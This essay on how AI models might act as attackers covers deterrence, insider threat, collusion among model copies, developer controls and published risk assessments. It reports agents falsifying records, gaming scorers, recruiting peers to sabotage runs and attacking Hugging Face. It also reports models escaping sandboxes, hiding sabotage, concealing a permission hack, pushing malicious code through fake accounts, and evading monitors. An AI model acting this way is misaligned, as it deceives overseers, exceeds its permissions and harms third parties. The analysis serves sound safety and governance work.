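An employee who would mind prison ten times as much as they would enjoy the money has an L of 10, and needs more than a 91 percent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. If L is 1, they need more than a 50 percent chance, and if L is 0, any chance is enough.

*AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper about hidden back doors in AI models, lists what different attackers risk if caught. States could face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions, human insiders could be prosecuted, and a misaligned AI could be retrained, modified or decommissioned.

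Whether the AI would count these as losses depends on its goals. An AI with a long-term goal would have a reason to avoid retraining, because the retrained model might no longer pursue that goal. This could deter it from attacking while its chances are poor. But if its developer is going to replace it next month anyway, its L is close to 0 and it has a reason to act now.

A threat can also lead an attacker to hide its actions. OpenAI's agents took the imagined threat of disqualification seriously, and at least 20 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with those records. They said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

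Agents that had nothing left to lose took more risks. Some believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they should not have seen, and others had almost no budget left. Agents acting as recruiters sought out these two groups and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help everyone else. One recruiter pointed out that the candidate would suffer "NO scoring value loss". Several agents agreed, and some ruined their runs as a result.

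A test score is a poor proxy for a prison sentence, so this is weak evidence about how a system with larger ambitions would respond to threats. But it suggests that developers can't assume the prospect of being shut down will keep a model honest.

### Finding the culprit

The Defense Science Board's case for deterrence assumed a few identifiable attackers with much to lose. Few companies can train a leading AI model, so governments can usually find the developer and threaten it with fines or lawsuits. The threat may make the developer more careful, but it deters the AI only if the AI cares what happens to its developer.

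An AI attacker is easier to identify than a human one while the AI is running on its developer's machines. Wijk and colleagues tried to match a random sample of 100 messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity. They could also read the agents' private reasoning, which investigators can rarely do with human suspects.

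The records have to be accurate, though, and about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts contained steps that the agents had deliberately falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test of the technique, but they acknowledge that subtler falsifications would have been harder to find.

An AI that had escaped to rented or stolen computers would be even harder to identify. Its victims would see attacks by AI agents, much like those a criminal ran against PaperCut's users, and would have no obvious way to tell whether a person was directing the agents.

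### Twenty-five days

The most capable attacker RAND describes is an operation with about 1,000 experts and several years to work. Over three years, 1,000 people do roughly 6 million hours of work. Ten thousand AI agents, each as skilled and as fast as one of those experts, would do the same amount of work in 25 days by running around the clock.

Today's agents don't match those experts at everything, and some of the work, such as recruiting a spy or tampering with a shipment of typewriters, takes months however many agents plan it. But the calculation shows that defenders should expect little protection from the slowness of a large operation when most of the work happens on computers.

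The agents first found working login details for Hugging Face on the morning of July 10. By the afternoon of July 11, one of them was running its own code on the company's servers, and hundreds of others had stopped their own tasks to help. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, which was quick compared with Mandiant's cases.

Developers can impose a speed limit that an AI doesn't naturally have by making it wait for permission, as Yudkowsky proposed, but people then have to give that permission. If 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour and a person can review one action a minute, the developer needs nearly 1,700 reviewers on duty at all times.

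Companies therefore ask people to approve only the riskiest actions and have AI models monitor the rest. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Already inside

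Most human attackers have to break in, but an AI that writes a company's software or answers its email has a login from the start because it needs one to do the work. For this reason, several groups now compare AI models with insiders.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the comparison in October 2026. According to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026), his reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not that the models are malicious. Companies already log what powerful employees do and limit what they can access. Nadella wants the same controls placed on models from the outside, along with an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task.

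The SL5 draft calls a misaligned AI "a distinct form of insider threat". Thiergart and colleagues have so far left out measures specific to this threat, but they expect defences against state attackers to provide much of the same protection. This seems right for theft, since a slow connection delays any thief equally. It seems less right for sabotage, because a developer who asks a model to write code has to let that code into its own systems.

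Organisations have also built their insider programmes around people. Pistillo and colleagues found that most of the American government's definitions refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes may not cover software. The government vets staff before giving them access to secrets and keeps vetting them afterwards. The American military has put AI models on classified networks, and its AI platform, GenAI.mil, has passed 1.3 million users.

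Some of the vetting has no equivalent for a model. An investigator can look into thirty years of an applicant's debts and friendships, but a new model has no such history. However, developers can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times to see what it does, which nobody can do with an applicant.

An insider can also work through other people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the safety argument for a company it calls RobotCorp with British government guidance on human insiders. It calls a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. But the RobotCorp argument left out that the AI might influence employees or help an outsider get in. The clinic's receptionist who resets passwords for confident callers would also be vulnerable to a persuasive AI.

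The paper adds that an AI with no motive to scheme may never pose these risks in practice. Whether an AI has such a motive depends on what training produces, and Pope and his critics disagree about that. A company can restrict a model's access without resolving their disagreement.

### Can copies keep a secret?

Large human conspiracies tend to leak. If each member of a plot has a 5 percent chance of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, a plot of ten people stays secret about 60 percent of the time, and a plot of 100 only 0.6 percent.

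Copies of a model may not decide independently. They have the same weights and training, so whatever leads one to join a plot may lead the others to join too. If 100 copies always made the same choice, their plot would stay secret 95 percent of the time, the same as a plot with one member. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) puts the share of human employees who are insider threats at under 0.1 percent, but warns that the share among a company's AI agents could be close to 100 percent.

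OpenAI's agents came fairly close to this. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. They thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this tendency. If so, developers might be able to train it away, but teams of agents would then be less useful.

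The agents sometimes got in each other's way, and some of their joint projects broke down in conflict. One agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious. A reader of the LessWrong post about *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted to know that agent's name so that people could honour it.

A few dissenters could expose a plot if they told somebody. If 53 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of alerting a person, there would be about a 93 percent chance that at least one would do so. But an agent that only declines to help doesn't warn anyone, so developers who want to benefit from dissent need to give models a way to report what they see and train them to use it.

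Copies of a model are also poor at checking one another. If two inspectors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss only 1 percent. But if the inspectors are copies of the same model, the second may miss nearly all the attacks that the first missed.

The investigators faced a version of this problem because they had far too much material to read in six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the copy that wrote this up did not make clear how deceptive the submission was. When the investigators asked another copy to review the write-up, it wrote that the first copy might have overstated the problem. They found no evidence that either copy was lying, but they could not rule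 out that the model had misled them elsewhere.

Constantin reports that Nadella wants companies to avoid letting a model check its own work or relying on a single model for an important result. Using a second company's model should help, although models trained on similar data may still share some blind spots.

The similarity between copies of an AI has one large benefit for defenders. Arresting one burglar doesn't reform the others, but a developer who corrects a fault in one copy can correct it in every copy they control.

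### What a developer can do to a model

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) makes that power to correct an attacker part of a broader argument that an AI is more limited than any human opponent. They pointed out that a developer can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas parents, teachers and police have to influence a brain from the outside. Developers can also repeat an experiment on a model exactly, in ways that would be illegal or impossible with a person. Belrose and Pope put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1 percent.

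*AI Integrity* describes a misaligned AI as "constrained by deployment environment". An AI developer can still copy, test, retrain and switch off a model, which a bank can't do to a gang planning to rob it. But models have changed a great deal since 2023, and developers have learned more about how far each of these powers extends.

Developers can inspect every number in a model without understanding the model. Nadella says engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to particular lines of code, but companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its weights or training data. Models write out much of their reasoning, and the July investigators learned a lot from reading it. Nadella calls such reasoning "non-negotiable" but says it isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's account of itself reliably faithful.

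Suppose a misaligned model recognises a test 90 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. If the tests are independent, it has only about a 0.5 percent chance of getting through 50 of them without misbehaving. But if every test shares some detail that shows it is a test, the model may pass all 50, and running another thousand with the same detail won't help. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This happened most often in the scenarios most relevant here, such as those about resisting shutdown.

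A bad test result is informative even if the model knew it was being tested, whereas a good result may not be. AISI gave Mythos Preview records in which a model had already taken some steps towards sabotaging a task, and asked it to continue from there. It continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and usually tried to hide it. It did not start any sabotage of its own accord in AISI's tests.

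**Retraining.** Developers can correct a model's behaviour only where somebody has noticed a problem. Retraining on those problems may also teach the model to hide others, as with the hypothetical programmer-AI whose developers rewarded it for flaws they couldn't detect.

**Switching off.** After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted access to it. This was more decisive than any arrest of a human gang could be. But it also prevented the investigators from running experiments on the model mainly responsible for the incident, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't run them either. A developer that puts a dangerous model out of reach has trouble learning more about it.

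The July attack also shows how much a model depends on its developer's hardware. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and the attack soon weakened considerably. The investigators don't know why the runs ended, so this looks more like luck, as with Maersk's power cut, than a successful defence, but it shows that ending the runs can weaken an attack.

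A human spy can leave the building and keep working, but a model would first have to copy its weights to other hardware, and large models need a lot of expensive hardware. If it did, the developer could not inspect, retrain or stop the copy. Keeping the weights on the developer's hardware matters more than any other single control, because most of the others depend on it.

An experimental model is also easier to switch off than one that people rely on. Browser makers may have kept trusting Comodo partly because so many websites depended on it, and an agency whose staff all depended on one model would have a similar reason to hesitate before switching it off.

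### Who would repair the damage?

So far, people responding to AI incidents have had much of what helped Maersk and Bybit survive, including time to act and outside help the attacker had not reached.

In the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents internet access during a test of hacking ability, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

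Something went wrong, people noticed, and they changed the system, which is how ordinary security is supposed to work. Every step relied on people and institutions that the agents had not disabled and that could still give orders to everyone involved.

A takeover, in which an AI gained control that people could not win back, would remove the outside rescuers. Suppliers helped Maersk recover and lenders helped Bybit, but nobody could help a society whose governments and companies had all lost control of the systems they run on. A long record of successful recoveries would therefore be poor evidence that people could recover from a takeover, because in every recorded case the rescuers were still there. This argument does not show that a takeover is likely.

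Defenders may not get a clear signal that they are approaching this point. One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. OpenAI's agents wrote tens of thousands of messages where people could later read them, but a more capable group might not leave such a record.

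### Which limits weaken as models improve?

More capable models can be riskier even when they behave better. If a new model misbehaves half as often but people trust it with work where a failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as large. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model up to that time and also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous mountains. Verma and Tkeshelashvili dislike the comparison because climbers choose their risks, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane, but their objection doesn't change the expected harm.

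The table compares today's models with a system more capable than its defenders. The last column is informed guesswork because nobody has built such a system.

| Limit | Today's models | A system more capable than its defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Money and skill | Partly holds, because developers set the budget and models make odd mistakes | Skill no longer limits it, but computing might |
| Easier targets elsewhere | Holds only if many targets would serve the AI's goal | The same |
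| Fear of punishment | Weak, and may encourage hiding | Weaker, if it expects to succeed |
| Few actors, whom defenders can identify | Mostly holds on the developer's own machines | Doubtful, since it might falsify the records |
| Human speed | Fails, unless developers make the AI wait | The same, if it can't get around the wait |
| Being outside the system | Fails wherever the AI has a login | The same |
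| Rivalry and leaks | Weak among copies, with a few dissenters | Unknown |
| Losses that people can undo | Has held so far | Fails after a takeover |
| Control by the developer | Strong for switching off, weaker for inspecting and testing | Lasts only while the weights and the off switch stay out of its reach |

Some limits, most obviously skill, weaken as the model improves, and others weaken as people change how they use it. A company that gives a model more access, or comes to depend on it, makes it a more dangerous insider even if the model itself stays the same. The company can reverse these choices, although this may be expensive.

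Rivalry among copies of an AI depends more on training than on capability, and nobody has much evidence about how it will change. Researchers could learn more by testing whether models report one another's misconduct when they have an easy way to do so.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like July's as agents become more capable. That seems right for controls that work mainly by making an attack tedious. Physical limits should hold up better. A model can't run without chips and electricity, and even a very intelligent one can't send two terabytes over a one-megabit connection in an afternoon.

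Even these limits depend on people, who have to keep the connection slow when a faster one would be convenient and decide when to cut the power. A more capable AI would be better able to persuade them not to, or to avoid giving them a reason to consider it.

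## How do AI developers accept the remaining risk from a model?

AI developers already run powerful models inside their own companies without knowing which limits will last, and some publish their reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic did so in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that made exploits much cheaper to develop. A security engineer would recognise most of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which contains a threat model, a list of possible attacks, an assessment of each safeguard and a judgement about the remaining risk.

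### Six kinds of sabotage

The attacker in this threat model is Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write code and produce data, often with little supervision, and it might abuse that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers six pathways:

1. The model does safety research slightly badly, over and over.
2. It spoils a few important experiments.
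3. It leaves back doors in code for later models to find.
4. It tampers with the training data of its successors.
5. It copies its weights to an outside computer and keeps running there.
6. It runs unsupervised on Anthropic's own computers.

Anthropic's list of routes to harm leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse of the model by people, and harm that begins with outside customers, few of whom had access to the model. Anthropic doesn't claim that the list is complete, but argues that most other routes would meet similar obstacles. That argument is as hard to check as whether an attack tree is complete.

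A pathway leads to harm only if the model attempts it and succeeds. Anthropic assesses the two separately, much as analysts using FAIR separate attempted attacks from the share that succeed. Anthropic judges whether the model would try from training records, the behaviour of earlier models, tests designed to tempt the model, and records of staff using the model for real work. It judges whether the model would succeed by testing Anthropic's own monitoring and the model's ability to hide what it is doing.

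Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be capable of every task the pathways require, if nobody were watching and it could keep trying. In Anthropic's account, the model is still a bounded attacker because it is bad at keeping secrets, and much of the case for its safety rests on that one bound.

### Eleven moderate, ten weak

Anthropic gives 21 reasons why the pathways are unlikely to lead to major harm. It grades eleven as moderate, ten as weak and none as strong.

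Weak barriers can combine to give better protection, but only if they don't all fail on the same attempts. Several of Anthropic's barriers could fail together, because a model that was good at hiding its intentions could both pass the tests of its character and avoid detection by the monitors.

Anthropic measured this ability with SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one while a monitor watches. Earlier models almost never escaped notice when they wrote out long reasoning. Mythos Preview escaped notice about 3.8 percent of the time, which is still low. A training mistake may have contributed to the increase. In about 8 percent of training episodes, the software that assigned rewards had access to the model's private reasoning. This can teach a model to leave out thoughts that lower its reward, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it did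 so here.

Anthropic says the monitoring also relies "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", because the model doesn't know where the weak points are. This conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should be secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Anthropic removed the details from the public version, partly to keep them out of future training data, but it will be hard to keep such secrets from models that help write the company's software.

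Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has 100 good opportunities to attack and independently takes each with a probability of 1 percent, the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack.

| Number of attacks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Exactly one | 37% |
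| Two or more | 26% |

Anthropic correctly says that "none" and "two or more" together come to about 63 percent, but more than half of that figure comes from models that never attack. Among those that do, 58 percent attack only once. The calculation limits the chance of a lone attack, but it doesn't show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to choose its rate so well. A higher rate would help the monitors, but a lower one would make an even larger share of the attacks lone ones.

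The best evidence that one barrier can catch what another misses comes from an exercise with a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers trained the model to put flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's auditors had caught the misaligned models in three earlier exercises but missed this one, which the monitoring caught.

Mythos Preview had also misbehaved in real work. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version that inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the evidence and described the removal as tidying up. Anthropic estimates that fewer than two in a million of the model's outputs involved this kind of dishonesty, and thinks the model was trying to finish its tasks rather than pursue a hidden goal.

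Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when first deploying it internally. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. They recommend "recurrent authorization", in which developers keep renewing their approval as evidence comes in.

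### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has revised its risk rating in response to new evidence. In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had in use that summer, and the company has published several ratings since.

| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
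| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

(The summary of Mythos 5's system card, the document that describes a model and its tests, gave the rating as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it on 25 June.)

The change in August followed several incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the tests that led AISI to tighten its procedures. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. In four other cases, Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an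 outside company had connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after these incidents. That is reasonable, but one of the four break-ins happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed that break-in, and that the company found it only in August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

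In April, Anthropic counted the lack of warning signs from earlier models, including Opus 4.6, as evidence that Mythos Preview was safe. It was looking for signs of a consistent hidden goal, and the January break-in did not reveal one. Still, the case shows that a developer can have a record of serious misbehaviour for months without knowing it.

An assessment can also be wrong because a safeguard it relies on is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without those filters. This was a failure to guard against misuse, not a sign of misalignment, but anyone who accepts residual risk assumes that the listed safeguards are running.

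### What 3.1 percent could mean

Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine a program. In the November results, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

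*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a separate set of tests in which investigators looked for signs of this suspicion inside the model. They found that the suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 breaks the rules only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected one in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, it broke the rules in about 5.4 percent of the others. If it suspected one in 90 percent, it broke them in 31 percent of the others. The same result could therefore come from a model that almost always respects the sandbox or from one that often ignores it when it thinks the situation is real.

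A model that suspects it is being tested could also look worse than it is. In the four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and a model that believes nothing is real may break rules it would otherwise follow. cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests.

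In April, Anthropic's main response to the problem of models recognising tests was to study real work instead. This provides good evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary work at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about rare situations in which it could do great damage, because a few months of ordinary work may not include any.

Anthropic kept its risk rating for Mythos 5.2 at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees but says such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes".

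### The model OpenAI turned down

OpenAI has refused to accept this kind of risk at least once. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in working without human help. These faults do the most harm in that kind of work.

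The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a commercial launch. But stopping the launch was easier than withdrawing a model that customers already depended on, and the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Keeping a model from the public also does little about Anthropic's six pathways, which all begin inside the developer. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI has added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, and it paused some training for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face. These measures are closer to an official's power to keep a system switched off.

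### Who signs?

An authorization to operate and Anthropic's April report do similar jobs, but they divide responsibility differently.

| | Federal agency | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | A named official | The company, with no individual named in the report |
| Who checks the evidence | Assessors whose findings the system's owner cannot change | Its own staff and invited outsiders |
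| What reopens the decision | An expiry date, a major change or a new flaw | New training runs or new findings |
| What forces a withdrawal | A risk the official finds unacceptable | No result specified in advance |
| Who bears the loss | The agency and the people in its files | Potentially everyone |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The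 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is close to a self-assessment.

The company can also change its own rules. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an earlier version of the policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 replaced this with a more flexible system in February 2026. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Federal agencies also depart from their rules, as OPM did when it extended its expired authorizations, but OPM's inspector general could object in public.

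Congress has not yet given anyone outside the companies the power to approve a model. As of 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Requiring approval only for release would miss models like Model 2, so evaluators inside the companies might matter more.

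### A risk that everyone bears

The best defence of Anthropic's practice is that outsiders can see its reasoning and argue with it. They know which safeguards Anthropic considers weak, and they saw the rating change after the incidents. OPM's applicants learned much less about the risk to their files. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a former sceptic of these reports credits Anthropic with disclosing failures it could have kept quiet, assuming it didn't leave out the worst ones.

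Nobody has loss data for an AI catastrophe, and Anthropic did not quantify "very low" in April. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, and that one of the six pathways would raise it to 3 percent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Mythos Preview follows that pathway, the model adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of the catastrophe, or about 8,000 deaths on average. So a risk most people would call very low can still be far too large for a company to accept on everyone's behalf. If the true chance of the model following that pathway were 1 in 100, years could pass without anyone noticing the error.

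Each developer also decides for itself whether to accept the remaining risk. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous model, the chance that at least one will do so is about 41 percent, and the more careful developers can't protect the public from that mistake. OpenAI has called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. A regulator with the power to block any developer's model would help prevent such mistakes, but would have no more data on past losses than the companies do.
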